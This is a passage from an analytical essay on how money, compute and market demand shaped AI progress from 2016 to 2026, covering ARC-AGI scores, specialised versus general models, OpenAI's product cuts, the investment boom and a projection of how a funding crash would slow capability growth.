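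On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the contest, announced a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1. It scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had included some of the public practice puzzles in its training, so o3 had already seen the format. Even so, its score was far above the roughly 5% that GPT-4o had achieved earlier that year.

ARC Prize has since made two harder versions. The table gives an early and a later score for each.

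| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-4o, 5% (2024) | o3, 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | o3, about 3% (2025) | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (spring 2026) | GPT-5.5, 0.43% (2026) | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% (2026) |

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules harder to combine. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 24% in the 2025 contest, which limits entrants to modest hardware. Laboratories with far more compute did much better, and by the spring of 2026 The Decoder considered the first two versions effectively solved.

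ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that both models scored below half a percent. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported.

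Performance improved rapidly within the year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to write, and 99.9% when it could also use OpenAI's tools for preserving its reasoning between steps and condensing long sessions. With those tools, it needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. Chollet had seen efficient learning as what separated people from language models, and on these games that difference had disappeared.

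ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. But OpenAI's product tools for managing long sessions raised the same model's score on this test of general ability from 62.7% to 99.9%. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted more of this sort of engineering.

### What the scores do to the claim

A defender of Chollet could reply that o3 and its successors are more than language models. ARC Prize (2025) considered AI reasoning systems about as important as the invention of language models, but still thought AGI would need new ideas. On this view, Chollet was right that making the old models larger would not be enough.

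That defends his view of the science better than his view of the history. OpenAI, the closed laboratory he blamed, produced the missing idea within three months of the interview and built it on top of a language model. The researchers who had turned to language models seem to have found a way back toward general AI.

In 2025 Chollet also shortened his own forecast for AGI, from about ten years away to about five. Taken literally, the new forecast is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years. If AGI arrives around 2030, a ten-year delay means that it would otherwise have arrived in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. A five-year delay means that other methods would have produced it by 2025. The claim was easier to believe when AGI looked further away, because the arrival date without the delay would also have been later.

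A smaller delay remains possible. Fast progress with language models shows that they were worth pursuing, but not that they were the best option, because nobody gave the alternatives comparable money and compute. Economic models of crowding predict this gap in the evidence, since once most researchers have adopted the leading method, there is little left to compare it with.

A small experiment from 2026 gives some idea of what a neglected method can do. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that has no neural network and searches for short sets of rules that explain a puzzle's examples. The program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 a puzzle, about the same share as the third-best entry in the 2025 contest solved of the private ones. Combined with the previous year's winning neural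 network, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

That is impressive for two people with a tiny budget, though far below what the large laboratories' models had already achieved. Nobody knows whether a thousand times the effort would close the gap or run into the same trouble as expert systems. Case and Danger don't want the field to abandon neural networks, and they used Claude, one of the commercial language models said to have crowded out other research, to help with their code and research.

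## Separate AI features against one general model, 2016 to 2026

Before ChatGPT, people who thought about the future of AI disagreed about what customers would buy. Some expected a huge range of separate AI services, each good at one job, while others expected customers to prefer systems that could take over whole tasks. A company that earns more from separate features has a reason to put its researchers on those, whereas one whose customers want a single system for everything has a reason to make that system more general.

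### Two forecasts

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for writing about nanotechnology, expected AI to take the form of separate services. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that companies have surprisingly weak practical reasons to build an AGI agent, meaning a single self-improving system that can do every kind of work. People value AI for the jobs it does, and no single job needs every ability. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers needs vision, planning and speech, but not the ability to write symphonies. Developers can build a component for each ability, test it separately and reuse it in other products.

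Drexler thought that when customers want something new, AI that develops AI can build it. He called the resulting collection of AI systems "comprehensive AI services" and thought it would cover every task an AGI could do. He didn't think the market required an AGI agent, but he still expected somebody to build one unless others prevented it, because so many people dream of one.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that the market would push toward agents. A tool AI gives advice and leaves a person to act on it, as a navigation app does, while an agent AI acts by itself. According to Gwern, people want to get to a place without having to drive, rather than be given directions to it.

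Gwern gave two reasons why agents would win. The first is that people slow tools down. If an AI takes ten minutes to do a job and a person takes ten minutes to check it, making the AI instant only halves the total time. The faster the AI gets, the more a customer gains by removing the person. People can also make the result worse. In chess contests where players used computers, the players contributed less and less, and from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided the games.

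The other reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and when to look something up gets better answers than one that can't. When a customer needs only a tool, an agent can also act as one by answering and then stopping.

The two forecasts overlap, because Drexler's services include agents with limited jobs, and an agent can be very narrow, like a program that only trades shares. But Gwern's point about delay favors general agents when the job is messy. An agent that arranges a business trip has to read emails, compare prices and use websites it has never seen. Whenever it lacks an ability, a person has to step in, which causes the delay Gwern describes.

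### What each kind costs

A company can spread the cost of training a general model over every market the model can serve. A specialised model can be much smaller, so it costs less to run, and its makers can test it thoroughly on its few tasks.

Suppose a general model costs T to train and c per task, while a specialised model costs t to train and d per task. If there are N markets that each need q tasks, one general model is cheaper than N specialised ones when:

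T + Nqc < N(t + qd)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is $1 billion, t is $20 million, c is 1 cent and d is 0.2 cents. If each market needs a billion tasks, the general model costs $8 million more to run in each market but saves $20 million in separate training. That leaves it $12 million ahead per market, so it pays for itself if it serves at least 84 markets. If each market needs 2.5 billion tasks, the extra running cost cancels the saving, and the general model can't pay for itself however many markets it serves.

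By this reasoning, specialised models should remain in use for a few very large, repetitive tasks, such as filtering spam, while general models take over the many small tasks that nobody would train a separate model for.

The formula assumes that both kinds of model do the job equally well. A general model may do it better, because what it learns from one task can help with another. The formula also assumes that the makers of a specialised model train it from scratch. Many now take an existing general model and train it a little more on their own data, which can cost thousands of dollars instead of millions. The resulting model still competes with general models for customers.

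### Specialists and generalists on the same tests

Researchers have often tested the two kinds of language model against each other. The table gives some of the best-known results from 2023 to 2025, all for models that are now well out of date.

| Test | Specialised system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about company reports | BloombergGPT, 43% | GPT-4, 76% |
| Finding names in financial documents | BloombergGPT, 61 | GPT-4, 57 |
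| Medical licensing questions | Med-PaLM 2, 86.5% | GPT-4 with Medprompt, 90.2% |
| 2024 programming olympiad | o1-ioi, 213 of 600 | o3, 396 of 600 |

The financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT in March 2023, a model it had trained from scratch on text that was about half financial. Xianzhi Li and colleagues, from Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan, compared Bloomberg's published scores with their own tests of GPT-4. GPT-4 was much better at questions that required calculations from a company's report, but slightly worse at picking out the names of people, companies and places. An older statistical method trained only to find names scored about 83 on that task, far above both models.

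The two models had very unequal budgets. Bloomberg's final training run used 512 chips for about 53 days, which would cost about $1.3 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. So the result mostly shows that a company selling to one market could not match the spending of a company selling to many.

Google gave Med-PaLM 2 extra training on medical questions. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, later changed only the prompt they gave GPT-4. Their method, Medprompt, finds practice questions similar to the new one and shows GPT-4 its own worked answers to them. It then asks the new question several times with the answer choices in different orders, and takes the most common answer. Medprompt raised GPT-4's score on medical questions from 81.7% to 90.2%.

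Daniel Jeong and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2024 by testing each medical model against the general model it was built from. When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical model did better in 12% of comparisons and worse in 38%, and the rest were statistical ties.

OpenAI built o1-ioi by giving its o1 model extra training and a hand-designed strategy for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system divided each problem into parts, wrote 10,000 programs for each part, grouped the ones that behaved alike and chose up to 50 to submit. It finished around the middle of the field in 2024. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems without the hand-designed strategy, and o3 scored high enough for a gold medal. It had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing that program's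 answers with those of its main solution.

Specialising o1 with the extra training and the strategy raised its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 1,673 to 2,214. But o3, the next general model, reached 2,724.

In 2025, a general model also did better than specialized systems in mathematics. In 2024, two DeepMind systems built only for mathematics solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025, a version of Google's general Gemini model solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. Google had given this version some extra mathematical training, so it was not purely a generalist.

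Specialized models can still take the lead for a while. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published a tiny network, trained only on puzzles, that scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger general model, scored lower. Within four months, a newer Gemini model scored far higher than both.

Specialised models have kept their place better in work unlike language, such as predicting protein shapes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools like AlphaFold. But they use language models for tasks such as reviewing literature, writing and coding, so the two kinds of model seem to do different work.

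Small models can also be the better choice for narrow, repetitive tasks where price matters. In 2024 Predibase, which sold tools for adapting small models, tested 310 of them on 31 tasks and found that they beat GPT-4 by 10 points on average. The result favored Predibase's business, but it fits the arithmetic above.

A frontier laboratory has less reason than most companies to build specialised models. If its next general model will soon overtake a specialised one, it can put the same months of work into the general model and improve all its products at once.

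### OpenAI cuts its "side quests"

OpenAI nevertheless worked on many separate products in 2025. It released the Sora video app and the Atlas browser, and announced a hardware project with the former Apple designer Jony Ive. Other teams worked on a racy chatbot and on AI for scientific research, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Employees often learned about new products from Sam Altman's social media posts, and some used a private chat, jokingly called "Making Sam's Tweets Reality", to discuss how to build them.

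Anthropic's tools for programmers and businesses sold well. The company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026, when OpenAI's was $24 billion.

In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, warned staff against being "distracted by side quests", Tangermann reported in *Panicked OpenAI Execs Cutting Projects as Walls Close In*. Simo wanted the company to concentrate on productivity, especially for businesses. In a memo quoted in The News International's *OpenAI’s desktop ‘superapp’ could transform how users interact with AI*, she wrote that spreading work across too many apps had slowed the company down and hurt quality.

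OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its browser Atlas in one desktop application. A spokeswoman said this would also help researchers focus on improving one central product, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser* (2026).

OpenAI discontinued Sora a few days later. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* reported that the app had fallen in the download charts after a popular launch, and that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, blamed a lack of compute. Disney had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal to use Disney characters in Sora, but the investment never closed, according to Jacobs (2026) in *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, ending $1 billion Disney deal*.

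OpenAI's video tool Sora is one of the clearer cases of a product crowding out research. A person quoted in BusinessWorld's *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney* said that running Sora had left other teams with less computing power. Sora's researchers then moved to long-term work on world models, AI systems that learn how objects move and interact.

When OpenAI launched the Sora app, it argued in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that systems that can simulate the world would be critical for training AI that deeply understands it. By ending the product, OpenAI cut its spending on a possible route to general AI as well as on entertainment.

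### Brockman's reasons

In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked Brockman why OpenAI was betting on its GPT language models when Sora had been making progress. Brockman first answered that OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two highest-priority applications, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. He said this was because customers wanted so much from every model.

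Brockman also described Sora as a "different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models. OpenAI could adapt the GPT models for speech, coding or science, but Sora had to be developed separately. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's image generator because it was built on the GPT design. In the earlier formula for a laboratory's general research, s is high for product work on GPT, because much of that work helps every other use of the model, and lower for work on the Sora app.

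Brockman claimed that text models will lead to AGI and considered that debate settled. He mentioned that an OpenAI model had solved a physicist's long-unsolved problem in 12 hours. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on these models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes", but said a lab has to choose.

Solving a physics problem doesn't prove that the same method will reach AGI, and Brockman owns a large stake in the company that made the bet. But later events in robotics supported his view. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers assumed that the best way to control robots was to build on models like Sora. By November, general models such as GPT-6 Astra could perform some robotic tasks directly. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI had therefore moved its robotics researchers into its main research team. Guanya Shi,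 a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, took this to mean that OpenAI no longer saw robotics as a special problem.

OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, which may have been another reason for the reorganisation. If general models keep improving at controlling robots, the company will have lost less by ending Sora than its researchers expected.

Sora may return as a specialised product. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was discussing access to the model with a startup that makes AI video for filmmakers. One of the startup's founders, Bill Peebles, had led Sora's research. A small company that serves only filmmakers can find such a model worth running even when a laboratory short of compute does not.

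### More general, or better packaged?

OpenAI released the combined application on July 9, 2026. It put ordinary chat, Codex and a new agent called ChatGPT Work in one desktop program with a built-in browser, and the company closed Atlas a month later. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* (2026) described Work as a general-purpose productivity agent. Work can gather information from a customer's files and websites, turn it into a spreadsheet or presentation, and keep working for hours.

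Some of this only packaged several models in one app, which saves customers some clicks but doesn't give any model new abilities. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), Codex kept its own view and history, and spoken conversations in the chat section ran on a separate model, GPT-Live. MacRumors reported that OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for chat in November. The Geek's *OpenAI объединит Чат и Work в настольном приложении ChatGPT*, a Russian report, describes a plan to merge the Chat and Work tabs but keep Codex separate.

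The Work agent is a bigger change because it can combine functions within one task. Suppose an application can search the web, run code and edit files. If each function has its own tab, the customer can ask for three things and has to carry the results between them. An agent that can use any of the functions, in any order and at most once each, can carry out 15 different sequences by itself. Burnell and colleagues judge a whole system including its tools, so by their standard the application with the agent is more general even if the underlying model is the same.

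Customers had already shown they wanted something like this. OpenAI built Codex for programmers, but by July more than 1 million of its roughly 5 million weekly users were using it for other work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). These users had found that an agent that could write code and handle files could also help with budgets and reports. This is good evidence for Gwern's forecast, although it comes from a company promoting its product.

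OpenAI chose to build general models while it still depended on donations, so customers did not start the move toward them. Researchers made the advances that let one model do so many jobs. Customers' choices mattered more in 2026, when compute was short and OpenAI had to decide what to drop. They rewarded agents that could handle many kinds of office work and gave OpenAI little reason to keep paying for video. Customers therefore pushed OpenAI toward generality within the work that businesses pay for, which could slow progress on abilities that few businesses want yet.

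The separate services Drexler described survive in OpenAI's plugins, which share one general model. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Codex plugins for particular jobs, including sales, product design and investment banking. Each plugin combines instructions with connections to other software. A banker and a designer can buy what look like different products, but OpenAI improves both when it improves the model.

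## The investment boom and what the money bought, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $150 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets, now mostly chips and data centres). They spent about $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI capital expenditure worldwide will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world GDP. The cloud companies leading this investment are spending most of their operating profits on it.

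### From customers to chips

In early 2026, Anthropic quickly turned rising sales into more computing capacity. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) more than tripled in the first quarter. In April it signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of computing capacity. It also agreed to pay a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, up to $15 billion a year to rent one data centre and part of another, which is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

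Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 are rough, especially for individual companies.

| | Millions of H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| World, chips sold | 20 |
| World, chips probably running | 12–16 |
| Google, whole company | 5 |
| Meta, whole company | 2.3 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 1 or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 |

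The world's total AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI's compute grew even faster, from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, but this was only 10 to 15% of the world total. The five frontier laboratories with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and those inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. Companies used much of the rest to select advertisements and videos for people's feeds or to serve cloud customers. So much of the money spent in the AI boom bought computers that did not directly advance general AI.

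The laboratories can take over some of that capacity. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than chip production. They already seem to be crowding out other users. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers the two companies the most likely cause. A university group testing an unfashionable idea on rented chips also has to pay the higher price.

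### Money raised on a promise

Sales explain only part of the boom. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion, roughly a tenth of annualised global spending on AI chips and data centres. Investors were paying for what they expected later, which could have been AGI or just a very large software business.

Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI reached AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed on a financial test in 2023, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors.

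This test measures earnings rather than ability. Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 alone, mainly from advertising, while a machine that matched people at everything would fail the test if it cost too much to run. The test also protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could not end the arrangement by announcing a scientific breakthrough. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

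*Finance and AI Timelines*, an April 2025 essay, tried to estimate from company valuations how much investors were paying for the chance of AGI and how much for the chance of another Google or Facebook. OpenAI was worth $260 billion, Anthropic $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, $32 billion. If all three were equally likely to reach AGI, the hope of AGI would account for $32 billion of each valuation, which is about half of Anthropic's but only an eighth of OpenAI's. The rest of OpenAI's valuation would be a bet on its becoming another Google or Facebook.

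The assumption of equal chances is doubtful, since OpenAI had far more compute than Safe Superintelligence. But the $32 billion valuation of a company with nothing to sell shows that companies could raise serious money on the promise of AGI alone, though not nearly as much as they could with a popular product as well.

Investors also look for signs that the technology is still improving. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street's fascination with one chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It says companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, hoping to keep the chart's line going up.

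### How fast models improved

METR's chart shows models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It was about an hour in March 2025, so at that pace it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) instead reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

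The newer tasks are harder, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work inside companies is much messier. Naam cites records from OpenAI and Google that show AI handling far shorter tasks in practice. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart. The chart is therefore better evidence that models are improving quickly than of how much work companies can give them.

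A second measure looks at pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's results on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began solving important open problems in mathematics. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

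In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had barely better pretraining than GPT-4, from early 2023. OpenAI's compute grew many times over in that period. Most of its progress came from work done after pretraining, especially teaching models to reason at length before they answer.

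Serving customers may be part of the reason. OpenAI charged much less for GPT-5.2 than it originally charged for GPT-4, so it probably used some of what it learned about pretraining to make models cheaper to run. Lower running costs help a company with hundreds of millions of users, but the loss doesn't measure them.

The sudden bend in the line could also be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. But the time horizons and the new results in mathematics also suggest that the bend is real.

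### More compute or better methods?

Money buys compute directly but better methods only indirectly, by paying for researchers and experiments. Knowing how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods would help us estimate how much progress money buys.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

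Combining this with Epoch AI's figures gives a rough division for OpenAI, whose compute grew about fourfold a year. Spending roughly tripled each year, and chips gave about 30% more computing per dollar. The three factors multiply:

3 × 1.3 × 2.8 ≈ 11

OpenAI's effective compute therefore grew about elevenfold each year. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms give each one's share of that growth: 46% for spending, 11% for better chips and 43% for better methods. By this measure, money directly bought a little under half of the progress.

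That is probably too low, because methods and compute depend on each other. The usual estimates imply that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined many of the inventions from those years, using small experiments and published results, and could explain an improvement of less than 100 times. Most of the remainder came from inventions that help more as models get larger, above all the switch from older language networks to the transformer.

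Suppose a new method cuts the cost of a large model by a factor of ten but saves nothing on a small one. A laboratory that can afford only small models gets no benefit from it, while a rich laboratory without the method pays ten times more than it needs to for a large model. The saving depends on both the method and the money, so any division of the credit between them is partly arbitrary.

More chips also help research by letting a laboratory test more ideas. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Those models came from a new method, but training them and having them generate longer reasoning both take a lot of compute.

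In 2026 the most capable models began doing a good part of the research themselves, which makes the division even harder. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez writes that METR ruled out extra compute as the cause, and that its best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

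Outsiders can't properly check how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

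OpenAI explains its own acceleration differently. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company credits mainly long-term research and investment in compute, and automation only partly. The two laboratories may simply differ, but their accounts can be partly reconciled. Compute that grows at a steady rate can produce much of the progress without explaining why progress got faster, and AI systems that do research also need investment in chips.

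### The forecast that profits would slow research

If money matters this much, investors who want it back sooner should be able to slow progress. *Finance and AI Timelines* made that argument in reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The essay predicted that a recession or a fall in share prices would make investors impatient, and that companies would then have to start making money within 12 to 18 months.

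The essay described two ways to do that. OpenAI could replace Google search and sell advertising, which would give it little reason to keep improving agents. Or a company could sell AI to businesses, which would take many salespeople and a lot of work fitting AI into each customer's software. Neither would need a superhuman AI researcher, which, according to the essay, would be unprofitable until it produced AGI.

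One respondent questioned whether investors had the power to do this. Sam Altman had defeated the OpenAI board that tried to remove him in 2023, and his investors showed little desire to stop him. The respondent also saw nothing new OpenAI could do to raise revenue, so the main way to improve profits would be to cut research. This argument doesn't help the optimists much, because cutting research slows a laboratory down whether or not it builds more products.

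According to another reply, a funding collapse would change who did the research more than whether it happened. Google could pay for its own research, Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic, and the American and Chinese governments might step in rather than lose a race.

The essay's 12-to-18-month period ended in October 2026. That month, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared earlier forecasts with what had happened.

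| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |

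Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Todd also reports that events overall had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Todd's own guess of $225 billion in revenue for the leading laboratories by the end of 2026, however, may prove too high. Forecasts for 2025 had been closer. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Progress exceeded expectations most in 2026, when the essay expected it to slow.

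The essay was partly right that the companies would turn toward paying businesses, and OpenAI dropped Sora partly for that reason. Investors were also more cautious than in *AI 2027*, at least at first. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's 2025 revenue slightly beat the scenario's figure, while its valuation, $500 billion that October, fell short.

But the essay wrongly assumed that businesses would want skills of little use in AI research. The most valuable customers wanted agents that could write software and work for hours without help, and the laboratories wanted the same agents for themselves. The essay's main condition also went untested, because money became more plentiful and nobody forced the laboratories to choose between this year's profits and the next model. The record shows that laboratories can earn a lot from customers while progressing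 very fast, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if investors wanted their money back.

### Cahn's warning about too much money

David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argued in the 2025 essay *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that the rush to build ever larger language models might make AGI less likely over the next ten to twenty years.

Cahn gave several reasons. Companies offered doctoral students so much money that few could sensibly stay at university. Researchers at these companies then worked toward results one to three years away, and office politics favoured fashionable ideas over unusual ones that can take years to prove. Cahn thought that if AGI needs a scientific discovery as well as better engineering, putting nearly everything into one approach will prove to be a mistake.

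These are the mechanisms March and Acemoglu described, applied to an industry with far more money. The first seems well founded, since companies were already hiring many new PhDs before the boom. But Cahn's evidence that the approach was failing has held up poorly. He wrote that progress on new models had tapered off and that leading researchers were pushing back their dates for AGI. In 2026 progress sped up, and many forecasters moved their dates closer.

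This weakens his conclusion without disproving it, since a neglected method may still matter. But any shortage of ideas now has to be weighed against the help that strong models give researchers, including those working on other methods.

Cahn also claimed that nothing short of AGI could justify the data centres companies were proposing, and the figures still support him. Even $100 billion in revenue is small next to $1 trillion in annual spending, and chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. Some of the spending pays for itself in other ways, such as better-targeted advertisements. But the gap between revenue and spending is large enough that investors could lose confidence while the technology is still improving.

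### What a crash would do

A crash would affect chips very differently depending on whether a company had installed them, was waiting for them, or had not ordered them yet.

Installed chips would keep working. Their owners have already paid for them and would rather rent them out cheaply than leave them idle. If a laboratory went bankrupt, another company could take over its data centres, and university researchers might find chips easier to afford. A GPU can train any kind of neural network, unlike the specialised Lisp machines of the 1980s, which had few other uses.

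Chips on order are less certain. Epoch AI estimates that buying GPUs takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three years. If investors stopped approving new projects, companies would probably finish those that were nearly done and cancel some of the others, so new computers would keep arriving for another year or two.

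The largest losses would come later, from chips that were never made because nobody had ordered them. A new chip factory takes four to five years to build. If manufacturers cancelled one in 2027, laboratories would notice the shortage in 2031 or 2032, perhaps long after investors had regained confidence.

Long lead times can slow growth even without a crash, because cautious investors wait for sales before paying for more compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had $1 trillion worth of computers around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. This slowdown had not appeared by 2026, when OpenAI planned to triple its annual spending on compute.

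A simple projection shows how a fall in spending would affect the world's stock of AI compute. It sets the stock at the end of 2026 to 100 units and assumes that it tripled that year, as Epoch AI expected, so 67 of the units are new. It also assumes that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year and that no chips wear out.

| Spending from 2027 | Compute at the end of 2027 | Compute at the end of 2028 |
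|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | 247 | 573 |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 187 | 299 |
| Falls by half and stays there | 143 | 200 |
| Stops | 100 | 100 |

Even if spending fell by half, the world's AI compute would double in two years. A crash that size would look terrible to investors, but laboratories would still have more chips each year.

Linking compute to ability requires another assumption. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker model ability as depending on training compute and methods, and methods as depending on the compute available for research. Since both compute and time horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the growth rate of time horizons should be proportional to that of compute.

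In the table, compute grows 5.73-fold in two years if the boom continues and twofold if spending halves. The ratio of the growth rates is:

ln 2 / ln 5.73 ≈ 0.4

Time horizons would therefore grow 40% as fast. If the boom continued, they would double every 3.6 months, rising from 27 hours to about 2,700 hours after two years, more than a year of one person's work. With spending halved, they would reach about 170 hours, or a month's work. They would have reached that level in nine or ten months if the boom had continued, so by the end of 2028 the crash would have delayed progress by a little over 14 months.

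That figure could be too high or too low. Laboratories might use cheap rentals to take a larger share of the world's chips, which would shorten the delay. If they lost their funding, they might have to accept a smaller share, which would lengthen it. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research without more compute, as METR thinks was happening at Anthropic. In the last row of the table, where spending stops, the model predicts no progress, although researchers with 100 units of compute and very capable AI assistants would surely keep finding better methods.

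## How laboratories divide computing between customers and research, 2024 to 2026

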